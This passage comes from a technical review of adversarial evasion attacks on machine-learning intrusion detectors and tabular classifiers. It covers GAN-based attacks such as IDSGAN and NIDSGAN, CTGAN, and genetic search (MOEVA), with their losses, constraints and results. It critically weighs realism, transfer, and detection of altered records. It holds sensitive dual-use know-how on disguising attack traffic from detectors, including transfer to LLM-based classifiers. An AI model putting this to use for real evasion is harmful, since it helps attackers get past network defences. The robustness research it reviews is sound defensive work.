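Researchers classify such tests by what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the detector's internals, such as its architecture and parameters. In a black-box test, the attacker knows none of this but may be able to submit records and observe the results. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) call tests with partial knowledge grey-box. IDSGAN is a black-box system, but Lin and colleagues set no limit on how many records it could submit.

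IDSGAN trains its discriminator to imitate the detector. The detector labels a mixture of normal records and altered attacks, and the discriminator learns to reproduce those labels, including the wrong ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's score, which changes smoothly. Labels alone are not enough to train it because, like the categories in CTGAN's output, they cannot change by tiny amounts.

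The two losses, both of which training tries to make as small as possible, are

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{s \in B_{\text{normal}}}[D(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \in B_{\text{attack}}}[D(s)], \qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}[D(G(M, N))].$$

*B* with the subscript "normal" is the set of records the detector labelled normal, and *B* with the subscript "attack" is the set it labelled attacks. *M* is a recorded attack and *N* is a list of nine random numbers. The discriminator lowers its loss by giving low scores to the first set and high scores to the second. The generator is then trained to make alterations that get a low score.

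Neither loss compares the altered record with real attacks. An ordinary GAN's discriminator would penalise a record that didn't look like a real one, but IDSGAN's discriminator penalises only records that the detector would catch. The altered record remains an attack only if the fields that the generator is not allowed to change are enough to make it one.

Lin and colleagues chose those fields by group. NSL-KDD has nine intrinsic fields, such as duration and protocol, and 13 content fields, such as the number of failed logins. Another nine fields describe connections in the previous two seconds, and ten host-based fields describe the last 100 connections. Using a study from 2000, the researchers decided which groups carry each kind of attack:

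| Attack | Groups kept fixed | Fixed fields | Changeable fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Intrinsic, two-second | 18 | 23 |
| Probe | Intrinsic, two-second, host-based | 28 | 13 |
| User-to-root, remote-to-local | Intrinsic, content | 22 | 19 |

This division is doubtful even for a simple flood. Suppose a record shows 200 connections to the victim in the previous two seconds. Unless the network was very busy, most of the last 100 connections must have gone to the victim too. IDSGAN keeps the two-second count but can set the host-based count, which covers those last 100 connections, to almost anything. It can also add failed logins to a flood of connections that never reached a login prompt.

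### Detection rates on NSL-KDD

Lin and colleagues trained seven detectors on half of NSL-KDD's training records and used the other half to train IDSGAN. They then used IDSGAN to alter attacks from the test set. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector caught. For the third column, the researchers also left 12 of the 23 changeable fields unaltered.

| Detector | Floods, original | Floods, altered | Floods, altered with 12 more fields fixed | User-to-root and remote-to-local, original | User-to-root and remote-to-local, altered |
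|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.4 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 82.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Logistic regression | 79.9 | 1.2 | 34.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Decision tree | 75.1 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 73.3 | 1.3 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 77.2 | 0.9 | 71.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The fall from about 80% to nearly zero made IDSGAN well known. Most of the detectors caught considerably more attacks when the generator had fewer fields to change, and k-nearest neighbours came close to its original detection rate. The third column shows how much the result depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to change, but it is not a more realistic estimate of evasion, because Lin and colleagues picked the additional fixed fields at random.

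The results for the two rare families are almost meaningless as a test of evasion. The support vector machine caught 0.7% of these attacks before IDSGAN altered them and none afterwards. Lin and colleagues measure the effect as 1 minus the later detection rate divided by the earlier one, which gives 100%, the same score as for naive Bayes on floods. But an attacker would have gained very little, because the detector was already missing more than 99% of the attacks. Lin and colleagues attribute these misses to the small number of training records.

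The percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The detectors were simple even in 2018, and Lin and colleagues describe their work as an academic exercise, tested on a benchmark but not on raw traffic.

### What Zolbayar and colleagues objected to

Zolbayar and colleagues argue that IDSGAN's choice of fixed fields rests on "prior and marginally related work", and that the fields that matter for an attack may differ between networks. They also object that IDSGAN can change the other fields by any amount. The flood example shows that both objections are sound.

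Another complaint is that Lin and colleagues trained their detectors on only half of the data, which weakens the detectors and makes the evasion results look better. This probably mattered little for floods, since about 23,000 training records remained, but it could have mattered a lot for user-to-root attacks, where halving the data would leave about 26.

The attacker received the other half of the data. Zolbayar and colleagues consider this close to a white-box test, because few real attackers could collect about 60,000 labelled records from the same source as the detector's.

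### NIDSGAN's loss and constraints

NIDSGAN's generator produces a list of changes, Δ*x*, to add to the recorded attack. Its loss has three parts:

$$L_G = L_{\text{evade}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{real}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{size}}, \qquad L_{\text{size}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2 - 0.3)\big].$$

The evasion loss is the cross-entropy for the benign class, so it falls as the detector assigns the altered record a higher probability of being benign. The realism loss, which has no equivalent in IDSGAN, comes from a Wasserstein critic with a gradient penalty that compares altered attacks with real ones.

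The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each field, after rescaling every field to run from 0 to 1. Changes of 0.2 in each of two fields have a combined size of 0.28, which is under the limit of 0.3, so they add no size penalty. A size of 0.35 exceeds the limit by 0.05 and adds only 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, to the loss.

The changes that Zolbayar and colleagues call small may not be small in the original units. If durations in the data run from 0 to 120 seconds, a change of 0.2 is 24 seconds, which is more than four times the length of the 5.19-second brute-force flow described earlier.

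Two rules then restrict the changes. A mask of ones and zeros multiplies Δ*x* to cancel changes to protected fields. These include fields that define the attack type, fields that the protocol requires to be zero, and categorical fields. After adding the remaining changes, the software clips each field to the minimum and maximum found in recorded attacks of the same class, such as floods.

These rules are stricter than IDSGAN's, but they treat each field separately, so nothing recalculates the byte rate when the duration changes. The critic discourages unusual combinations of values but, as with CTGAN, is unlikely to penalise a rate that is a few per cent off.

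The class ranges also depend on how much data the researchers have. With changes of size below 0.1, NIDSGAN evaded the detector with nearly all denial-of-service and port-scan flows in CIC-IDS2017, but with only 5% of botnet flows. Zolbayar and colleagues attribute this to the small number of botnet records, which makes the allowed ranges narrow. If so, the low botnet rate is not evidence of a strong detector. But infiltration is an even smaller class, and NIDSGAN succeeded with nearly all of it, so class size cannot be the whole explanation.

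### Results with different amounts of access

The researchers tested NIDSGAN on three neural-network detectors, two from earlier papers (AlertNet and DeepNet) and one of their own (IdsNet). They counted an alteration as successful only if it changed the detector's label from malicious to benign, so attacks that the detector had already missed did not count.

In the white-box test, nearly all the altered records evaded detection on both NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017. With the constraints enforced, the changes had to be about twice as large as without them to reach 80% success.

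In the black-box test, the attacker submits a limited number of records, notes the labels and trains a local copy of the detector on them. The generator then learns to evade the copy. The success rates were:

| Records available to the attacker | AlertNet, NSL-KDD | DeepNet, NSL-KDD | IdsNet, NSL-KDD | All three, CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 27% | 19% | 90–96% |
| 740 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98–99% |
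| 3,600 | 88% | 83% | 81% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 85% | 96% | 99% |

A "restricted" version allows the attacker at most 740 initial records and up to twice as many further queries. The attacker uses the queries to learn how the detector labels altered records, then retrains the copy on those labels. With 740 initial records, this raised the success rates on NSL-KDD to between 64% and 70%. Zolbayar and colleagues summarise NIDSGAN's success rates across their experiments as 99% in the white-box setting, 85% in the black-box setting and 70% in the restricted one.

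Their black-box attacker still has an advantage that a real one would lack. The paper describes the attacker's records as separate from the detector's training data, but the researchers drew both from the same original training set. The detector and the attacker's copy of it therefore learned from traffic recorded on the same simulated network. An attacker who had to collect traffic elsewhere might get a much poorer copy.

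Zolbayar and colleagues also compared NIDSGAN with IDSGAN. Without constraints, both evaded the detector every time. With NIDSGAN's constraints and 60,000 records, IDSGAN evaded it 19% of the time and NIDSGAN 96%. This is good evidence that IDSGAN relied on changes that the constraints forbid. It is weaker evidence about which generator is better, because only NIDSGAN was designed to follow the constraints.

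Reported success rates for later systems vary widely. According to Alauthman and colleagues, SGAN-IDS reduced the detection rates of five detectors by an average of about 16%, while DEMGAN evaded detection 97% of the time on one dataset and 88% on another. Ranking systems by success rate would be misleading, since a system can score higher simply because its designers allowed more changes. *NetDiffuser* (2026) uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN and enforces constraints specific to network traffic.

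### From an altered row to real packets

IDSGAN and NIDSGAN both work in the feature space, whereas an attacker has to work in the problem space of packets and programs. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the connection between the two as a function,

$$\varphi(z) = x,$$

where *z* is the real object, here a sequence of packets, and *x* is the row computed from it. CICFlowMeter performs this calculation for a flow. Going backwards is much harder. Many packet sequences can produce the same row, and some rows have no packet sequence that produces them.

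Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an attacker could edit the row directly only by controlling the software that computes it, and that someone with that much access would have easier ways to avoid an alert. Attackers normally have to change the traffic instead.

The brute-force record shows what this means for a test:

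| Field | Original | Permissible change | Impossible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5.19 s | 8.00 s | 5.19 s |
| Forward packets | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Forward bytes | 1,022 | 1,022 | 1,022 |
| Mean forward packet size | 146 bytes | 146 bytes | 146 bytes |
| Backward packets | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Backward bytes | 2,321 | 2,321 | 2,321 |
| Bytes per second | 644 | 418 | 644 |

In the permissible version, the password-guessing program pauses for longer, so the byte rate falls while the totals stay the same. The fields for the gaps between packets, which the table leaves out, would also have to increase. The program can still test its password if the server keeps the connection open.

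The impossible version doubles the number of forward packets to fourteen and changes nothing else. Fourteen packets with a mean of 146 bytes would contain 2,044 bytes, but the record still lists 1,022. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) explains more generally that packet counts limit the possible ratios of bytes to packets, so no real flow could produce a record that violates this relation.

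This row could pass NIDSGAN's rules. A mask that permits changes to the packet count does not adjust the mean, and 14 packets would be within the valid range if any recorded brute-force flow had that many. The row's mean packet size would also lie between the smallest and the largest, as required by the rule that Zaro restores after each alteration.

A valid test needs more than arithmetic consistency. Pierazzi and colleagues also ask what changes the attacker can make, whether the altered object still does its malicious job, whether it would look plausible to a person inspecting it, and whether it would survive any filtering before the classifier. Their method produced working Android malware that evaded a detector, usually within minutes, which shows that an attacker can sometimes meet all these conditions. The common practice of testing adversarial examples in the feature space is therefore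 not enough reason to dismiss them.

Zolbayar and colleagues left the equivalent step for network traffic to future work. They name existing tools for replaying packets but do not report building packets that match NIDSGAN's rows. The results are best read as evidence of a weakness in the model, but they do not show that every altered row could occur as traffic. Nassiri et al. (2026) interpret their own feature-space tests the same way in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*.

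Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used an existing method called PANDA, which represents 235 packets as an image and alters only the part that encodes the time between packets. The image can be converted back into packets, so PANDA should avoid the usual difficulty of turning altered data into real traffic. In memory, the altered images changed the detector's scores, but when the researchers saved them as packet files and read them back, the scores returned almost to their original, malicious values. Much of the alteration was lost because real timestamps must move forward and the file stores them in whole microseconds.

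### Which fields an attacker controls

Researchers disagree about which fields an attacker can change. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts NSL-KDD's 41 fields into three groups. The attacker directly controls 20 fields, such as the number of bytes their own machine sends, and indirectly controls 9, such as statistics over many connections. The other 12, such as the number of bytes the victim sends, are outside the attacker's control. Li alters only the 20 directly controlled fields.

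Li and Zaro both leave the server's replies unchanged. Li lets the attacker change TCP flags set by the sender but keeps the gaps between packets fixed, while Zaro lets the attacker change the gaps but keeps those flags fixed. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) goes further than either and lets the attacker change the number of backward packets and bytes, on the grounds that an attacker can inject extra traffic. It then recalculates the fields that depend on those numbers.

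Keeping the server's replies fixed can also produce impossible records. Under TCP, the server acknowledges the data it receives, so a client that sends more packets will usually get more back. A longer or malformed request may also produce a different reply. Pierazzi and colleagues call such knock-on changes side-effect features. In the brute-force flow, the attacker can't freely choose the number of backward bytes, but it may change from 2,321 if the attacker alters the request. The only reliable way to find the new value is to send the altered request to a server.

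A test can also change so much that the label becomes questionable. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves each attack part of the way towards the average benign flow:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon(\mu - x).$$

Here *μ* is the benign average and *ε* runs from 0 to 1. At *ε* = 1, all the changeable fields of every attack equal the benign average. If the detector then labels the record benign, it may well be right, because those fields no longer distinguish the attack from benign traffic.

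### Whether altered records work on other detectors

Both IDSGAN and the black-box version of NIDSGAN need the detector's labels. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that attackers can usually get them, because alerts go to the defender's staff and repeated attempts may attract attention. elShehaby and Matrawy agree, and consider attacks that need no queries more practical. In one such attack, the attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, alters records until they evade the substitute, and relies on transfer, meaning that the same records also evade the real detector.

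Li tested it on five datasets with a substitute made of decision trees (XGBoost). The targets were another tree-based detector, a neural network, and several large language models that read each flow record as text. The table gives the share of correctly classified records that the target got wrong after alteration:

| Dataset | LightGBM (trees) | Neural network | Language models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
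| NSL-KDD | 32% | 1% | 29% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 33% | 6% | 29% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 48% | 22% | 69% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 8% | 1% | 54% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 44% | 4% | 31% |

Li rightly warns against concluding from these results that the neural network is very robust. The alterations exploited the thresholds of a tree-based detector, which a neural network does not share. Alterations made with a neural network as the substitute might work much better. Li tried two other substitutes, one of them a neural network, but only against the language models, where all three substitutes worked about equally well.

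The percentages also overstate evasion. They include normal flows that the target mistook for attacks. Li also counts any wrong label as a success, so a flood mislabelled as a probe counts even though it would still raise an alert. Some altered records contained fractional packet counts, and on NSL-KDD, rounding these to whole numbers reduced success by 22–26% for the larger changes.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight methods to alter attacks to evade a neural network, then tested them on 14 other detectors. The alterations often transferred well. On a test set that combined altered and unaltered attacks, the neural network's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.57. The recall of a random forest that was not used to make the alterations fell almost as far, from 0.97 to 0.65, while LightGBM's fell only from 0.98 to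 0.87.

The average recall over all 15 detectors fell from 0.87 to 0.67, which understates the effect because about half of the attacks in the test were unaltered. For the altered attacks alone, the paper's abstract gives an average evasion rate of 41%, but its main text gives 56%. The 56% figure is the right one because it matches the recall. The test had 230,879 unaltered attacks and 205,224 altered ones. If the detectors caught 87% of the unaltered attacks and 67% of all attacks, they caught about 44% of the altered ones and missed 56%.

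NIDSGAN's results agree with Alatawi's. Records altered to evade AlertNet and DeepNet also evaded four older types of detector about 70% of the time on CIC-IDS2017 and 61% on NSL-KDD. These results are not enough to conclude that neural networks make better substitutes than trees. Alatawi did not require the altered records to correspond to possible traffic, whereas Li changed only fields that the attacker controls, so Li's stricter rules could explain part of the difference between their results.

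In practice, the target detector may also change. elShehaby and Matrawy found that regularly retraining a detector on new data can make adversarial examples less effective, even when the new data contain no adversarial examples. A substitute that once resembled the detector may gradually become less like it.

### How well detectors can spot altered records

Alatawi also trained detectors to recognise altered attacks as a separate class. The best one, a combination of LightGBM models, let only 3% of the altered attacks pass as normal. Another classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight methods had altered a record.

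These scores are high, but the training and test records came from the same eight methods. Alatawi acknowledges that the second classifier's accuracy does not show how it would perform on methods absent from its training. The alterations may also be easy to detect for a trivial reason, such as fractional packet counts, which can reveal that a record was generated. Repeating the test with rounded counts and recalculated rates would show how much of the accuracy depended on such traces.

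Bunzel and Siwakoti built two systems to detect PANDA's changes to packet timing. The first checks for unusual errors in the timing part of the image. It caught 38,947 of 39,058 altered samples and raised two false alarms, but it caught about a quarter of the altered samples for two kinds of attack on one smart light bulb. The second checks the timing of packets read back from saved files, and it caught 1,323 of 1,342.

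Neither result shows that the systems would stop a working attack. The image-based system examined the alterations while they were still in memory, before conversion to packets removed most of their effect on the intrusion detector. The other system examined real packet files, in which the alterations had largely stopped fooling the detector. A more useful test would use altered packets that still evade the detector after being saved and reloaded. Both systems focus on timing because their designers knew that PANDA changes nothing else, so an attacker who altered packet sizes instead might evade them.

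## Turning CTGAN into an attack on a classifier

In *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024) trained CTGAN and three other table generators to produce altered records that a classifier gets wrong. CTGAN's records rarely caused more mistakes than the originals. An older Wasserstein GAN did much better, and a genetic algorithm that searched separately for a way to alter each record usually did best. None of the four datasets consists of network flows, so the error rates do not apply to intrusion detectors.

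### A real record as input

The adversarial CTGAN starts from a real record *x* instead of random numbers and returns an altered one, *x* + *δ*, where *δ* is the list of changes. Training lowers the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} - \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \beta L_{\text{size}}, \qquad L_{\text{size}} = \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

*L* with the subscript "gen" is the generator's original loss. For a GAN, it falls when the second network scores the altered record as more realistic. CTGAN's loss normally also penalizes the generator when a record lacks the requested category, but Dyrmishi and colleagues removed that penalty. They therefore tested CTGAN without part of the mechanism that makes it attractive for generating rare attacks.

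The adversarial term is the classifier's loss on the altered record, computed with the correct label. Because of the minus sign, the generator's loss falls as the classifier's loss rises. The last term penalises large changes. NIDSGAN combines the same three aims but does not penalise changes below a set size.

Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 10 and that the classifier gives an attack record a 0.9 probability of being an attack. The classifier's loss is then 0.11, so the unaltered record contributes −1.1 to the last two terms. If a change of size 0.3 lowers the probability to 0.2, the classifier's loss rises to 1.61 and the contribution becomes −16.1 + 3, or −13.1. Training therefore strongly favors this change. If lowering the probability to 0.2 took a change of size 2, the contribution would be +3.9, and leaving the record unaltered would be better.

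The generator learns how each small change affects the classifier's loss, so this is a white-box test. The main reason to try generators is speed, because a trained generator can alter a new record in a single pass, whereas conventional attacks repeat many steps for every record.

### Repairing a flow record by hand

Dyrmishi and colleagues express domain constraints as linear inequalities:

$$\sum_k w_k x_k + b \ge 0.$$

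Each *x* is a column, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* define the rule. For example, the rule that the mean packet size is at least the smallest packet size becomes mean − smallest ≥ 0, with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0.

The other generators break such rules about as often as CTGAN does. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* gives the percentage of generated records that broke at least one rule on the four datasets that Dyrmishi and colleagues later used:

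| Generator | Web addresses (URL) | Intensive-care patients (WiDS) | Home-equity credit (Heloc) | Steel-plate faults (FSP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN | 11.1 | 98.2 | 57.0 | 70.7 |
| TableGAN | 4.9 | 96.4 | 45.6 | 71.6 |
| CTGAN | 3.1 | 99.9 | 41.6 | 74.3 |
| TVAE | 3.0 | 99.9 | 55.5 | 66.4 |

The same paper introduced a layer that repairs these records. It goes through the columns in a fixed order. For each one, it works out the lowest value *l* and the highest value *u* that the rules allow, given the columns it has already settled. It then moves the generated value into that range if necessary:

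$$x'_i = \min(\max(x_i,\, l_i),\, u_i).$$

Take the seven forward packets of the brute-force record described earlier. Suppose that a generator changes the smallest packet to 160 bytes and the mean to 130. The rules are that the smallest packet cannot be negative, the mean must lie between the smallest and the largest, and no packet exceeds 1,460 bytes. The layer repairs the record as follows, working from top to bottom:

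| Field | Recorded | Generated | Allowed range | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest forward packet | 0 | 160 | 0 to 1,460 | 160 |
| Largest forward packet | 372 | 372 | 160 to 1,460 | 372 |
| Mean forward packet | 146 | 130 | 160 to 372 | 160 |

The lower limit of 160 for the largest packet comes from combining two rules. The mean must be at least the smallest packet and at most the largest, so the largest must be at least the smallest. The layer derives such combined rules in advance. Without this one, it could accept a largest packet of 150 bytes, which would leave no possible value for the mean.

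The result also depends on the order in which the layer sets the values. If it set the mean first, it would keep the mean at 130 and lower the smallest packet size to 130. Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random order.

The repaired record satisfies every rule but is still impossible. Six packets of at least 160 bytes and one of 372 add up to at least 1,332 bytes, so the mean cannot be below 190. The record also lists 1,022 forward bytes, although seven packets with a mean of 160 would contain 1,120. A linear inequality cannot express the missing rules, which multiply one column by another, such as packet count by mean size. It also cannot express the rule for byte rate, which involves division.

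Later methods cover more kinds of rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) allows rules with multiplication and division, and recalculates a column when a rule defines it in terms of others. It could therefore correct the byte rate after each change in duration. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) extends the repair layer to either-or rules. Flow records need these too, because a flow must either have backward packets or have no backward bytes. On all five of the paper's datasets, CTGAN still produced records that broke such rules with the original layer, but none with the new one.

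### Repair during training and repair at sampling

The layer can repair records throughout training or only when the finished generator produces them. If it runs during training, the second network and the target classifier both receive the repaired records, so the generator can learn which changes still fool the classifier after repair. If it runs only after training, the generator has learned to fool the classifier with records that may be impossible, and repairing them may undo the changes that fooled it.

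The results of Dyrmishi and colleagues do not show that repair during training produced the better attack, although one would therefore expect it to and they conclude that it did. Across 48 combinations of generator, dataset and classifier, repair at sampling had the higher success rate in 20 and repair during training in 15, with 13 ties. For CTGAN alone, repair during training was better in five cases and worse in three.

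Both kinds of repair usually worked better than no repair, partly because an altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failure. Repair added almost nothing to CTGAN's sampling time, but using it during training made training take 1.4 to 2.1 times as long.

### How often the altered records succeeded

Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked three neural classifiers for tabular data (TorchRLN, VIME and TabTransformer) and averaged the results over five runs. An attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled the altered record, the record followed the rules and the change was small enough. The paper gives the size limit as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another. The limit was more likely 0.5, because Simonetto and colleagues, a group that includes one of the same researchers, used that value in related experiments.

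These are the success rates against TabTransformer, in per cent. CPGD and CAPGD are attacks that follow the classifier's gradients, and MOEVA is the genetic algorithm.

| Attack | URL | WiDS | Heloc | FSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary error rate) | 9 | 22 | 28 | 35 |
| CTGAN, no repair | 7 | 3 | 18 | 7 |
| CTGAN, repair at sampling | 7 | 22 | 26 | 46 |
| CTGAN, repair during training | 7 | 20 | 32 | 46 |
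| Wasserstein GAN, best of the three versions | 60 | 22 | 95 | 54 |
| CPGD | 85 | 61 | 27 | 45 |
| CAPGD | 59 | 53 | 38 | 46 |
| MOEVA | 85 | 64 | 100 | 74 |

CTGAN without repair did not exceed the ordinary error rate in any of the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier. It exceeded that rate in one combination with repair at sampling, and in five with repair during training, by at most 11 percentage points.

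The ordinary error rate is the right comparison because the success rates appear to include records the classifier already got wrong. If so, a generator that changed nothing would score exactly the ordinary error rate, as CTGAN with repair at sampling did in five of the twelve settings. Unrepaired CTGAN could score lower by breaking rules, making changes that were too large, or accidentally correcting the classifier's mistakes.

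TVAE raised TorchRLN's error rate on the credit data from 28% to 60%, although Dyrmishi and colleagues say that only the Wasserstein GAN raised error rates significantly. On the intensive-care data, the Wasserstein GAN never beat the ordinary error rate. MOEVA had the highest success rate in nine of the twelve settings, including two ties with CPGD.

### Why CTGAN made a poor attacker

A generator that makes small changes to a record must first reproduce nearly all of it, and CTGAN was not designed to do that. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compared a GAN with a variational autoencoder at copying census records. The autoencoder got 98.6% of the categories right and the GAN 11.6%. If the software measures distance on one-hot labels, one wrong category moves the record by √2 (about 1.41), nearly three times the probable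 limit of 0.5.

Poor copying cannot be the whole explanation, because TVAE is an autoencoder and usually did no better than CTGAN. Another likely cause is that both generators had to alter each record correctly in one pass. A method by He and colleagues also used an autoencoder, but it searched for up to 300 steps per record, adjusting the record's compressed version until the classifier got the decoded record wrong. It fooled a TabTransformer with 97% of phishing records. The adversarial TVAE had a 1% success rate on its web-address data, although the comparison is loose because He and colleagues set no fixed limit on the changes and did not enforce domain rules.

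Their method also needed plenty of data. On a credit dataset with only 1,000 records, its success rate was 13% or less, while attacks that altered the records directly fooled the classifiers at least 87% of the time. The method may also work poorly for the rarest attacks in CIC-IDS2017, such as infiltration.

### Search-based attacks on network data

MOEVA keeps a population of altered versions of one record. It combines and mutates them, then selects those that do best at getting a wrong label from the classifier, staying close to the original and breaking no rules. It needs no gradients, so it can also attack decision trees.

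Simonetto and colleagues tested it on data that are much closer to intrusion detection: botnet and legitimate traffic from the Czech Technical University (CTU), with 360 linear rules. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on botnet records, in per cent, before and after the attacks:

| Classifier | Before | After CAPGD | After MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
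| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

All five classifiers looked robust when tested with the gradient attack alone. RLN still looked robust after MOEVA, but only because the search was short. When the researchers doubled the number of search steps to 200, the accuracy of both RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and with 1,000 steps it fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longest search. The researchers ran all these attacks in feature space only.

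On the other three datasets, CAPGD sometimes succeeded where MOEVA failed. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined them, running the faster CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. The combination had the best or joint-best result in 19 of 20 settings. The two gradient attacks, CAPGD and CPGD, are harder to rank, because CPGD barely affected the classifiers on web addresses in their study, yet Dyrmishi and colleagues report success rates of 62% to 94% for it on the same data.

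### What later benchmarks add

*TabularBench* (2024) adopted the combined attack as its standard test and applied it to more than 200 models. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five white-box attacks on eleven datasets but included neither generators nor genetic search. Neither benchmark therefore shows whether CTGAN's low ranking is correct. More recent work does support the broader point that results depend on how extensively an attack searches and whether it follows the rules while searching.

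*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attacked classifiers of loan applications in two ways. The first ignored the domain rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, which left an average of 3.7 successful records. The second built the rules and the limits on what an applicant can change into the attack, and produced an average of 2,832.3. A tester who only filters out invalid records afterwards could therefore mistake a weak classifier for a strong one.

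*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on an intrusion detector that uses four fields of each flow. Two search methods designed for images made the detector label every attack benign, but they did so by using nonsensical values. One wrote values as high as 247,739 in fields that can only be 0 or 1. The researchers multiplied the 100% success rate by a distance-based penalty for unrealistic changes, which reduced it to 0.14%. Because of this calculation, the 0.14% is not the share of evasions that were valid.

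Attacks that kept each field in a valid format still succeeded 12% to 85% of the time, except for one method that never evaded the detector. The detector's overall robustness score was 65 out of 100 when the researchers averaged over the methods, and 13 when they counted only the most effective ones. The lower score is more relevant if an adversary can choose the method.

Even the valid-looking evasions may not be usable attacks. The typical changes measured about 2 or 4, which corresponds to one or two changed categories, and the only categorical features were the protocol and the connection state. Switching a password-guessing flow from TCP to UDP, for example, would leave a valid entry in the protocol column, but the attack would no longer work against an ordinary web server.

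### CTGAN trained on misclassified records

Lunga and Sreehari (2024), in *Undermining Image and Text Classification Algorithms Using Adversarial Attacks*, turned an unmodified CTGAN into an attack by choosing what to train it on. They first trained a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost to recognise fraudulent bank accounts, using equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate accounts. They then collected the 153 test records that all three classifiers got wrong, 139 of them fraudulent, and used CTGAN and SMOTE to produce more records like them.

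| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fraud caught before | Fraud caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91% | 69% | 92% | 59% |
| Random forest | 94% | 62% | 90% | 45% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 66% | 92% | 53% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts. In those counts, legitimate accounts appear to be the "positive" class, so the "false positives" would be missed frauds.

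The idea is sensible and could be applied to the attacks that an intrusion detector misses. But the experiment cannot show that choosing difficult records caused the fall in accuracy, because Lunga and Sreehari did not train a second CTGAN on ordinary records for comparison. Poorly generated records of any kind might have lowered accuracy as much, and this CTGAN was probably poorly trained. It had 153 records and a batch size of 500, so each of its 100 epochs would have been a single batch, or about 100 updates in all.

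Fraudulent records also rose from about half of the total to about two-thirds, which explains part of the fall in accuracy but not the fall in the share of fraud caught. Some of the generated records may also have had the wrong label.

This method uses the classifiers' mistakes only once, to choose the training data. CTGAN receives no feedback on whether its new records fool a classifier, so it cannot improve a record that almost succeeds, as MOEVA can.

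### Sampling and searching

A detector that passes a test of sampled CTGAN records may therefore still be easy to evade. Suppose one in a thousand variations of a botnet flow gets past it. A test with 1,000 sampled variations would contain about one such variation, and the detector would score about 99.9%. An attacker who can try variations and learn from the results needs to find only one. On the credit data, TabTransformer classified 72% of the ordinary records correctly, yet MOEVA found a successful alteration for practically every record.

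Nassiri et al. compared optimised changes with random noise of the same maximum size on two intrusion datasets. The optimised changes fooled the classifiers more often, by up to 38.5 percentage points on CIC-IDS2017 and 54.3 on N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from internet-connected devices. With the largest changes on N-BaIoT, for instance, XGBoost misclassified 65% of the optimised records but only 26% of the noisy ones.

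On CIC-IDS2017, however, the largest random changes fooled one classifier, TabICL, almost as often as optimised changes did. Random changes can therefore expose a very fragile classifier, but CTGAN's samples are a milder test than this noise because CTGAN is trained to stay close to the distribution of recorded traffic.

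## Altered known attacks compared with unseen attack families

The tests described so far start from attacks that resemble the detector's training data, but operators also need to know whether a detector would catch a new kind of attack. Intrusion-detection researchers often use "zero-day" for any type of attack that was absent from training, though the term strictly refers to attacks on a software flaw that its maker has not yet fixed. Recordings of new attacks are scarce by definition, so some researchers use synthetic variants of known ones instead.

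Zaro originally planned to do the same, testing detectors on altered and mixed attacks and leaving real attack families out of training to check that the synthetic attacks behaved like new ones. They did not, and this mismatch became the subject of the paper. Four detectors each caught at least 90.9% of the altered attacks, but on average only 22.8% to 76.2% of the attacks from a family they had never trained on.

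### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

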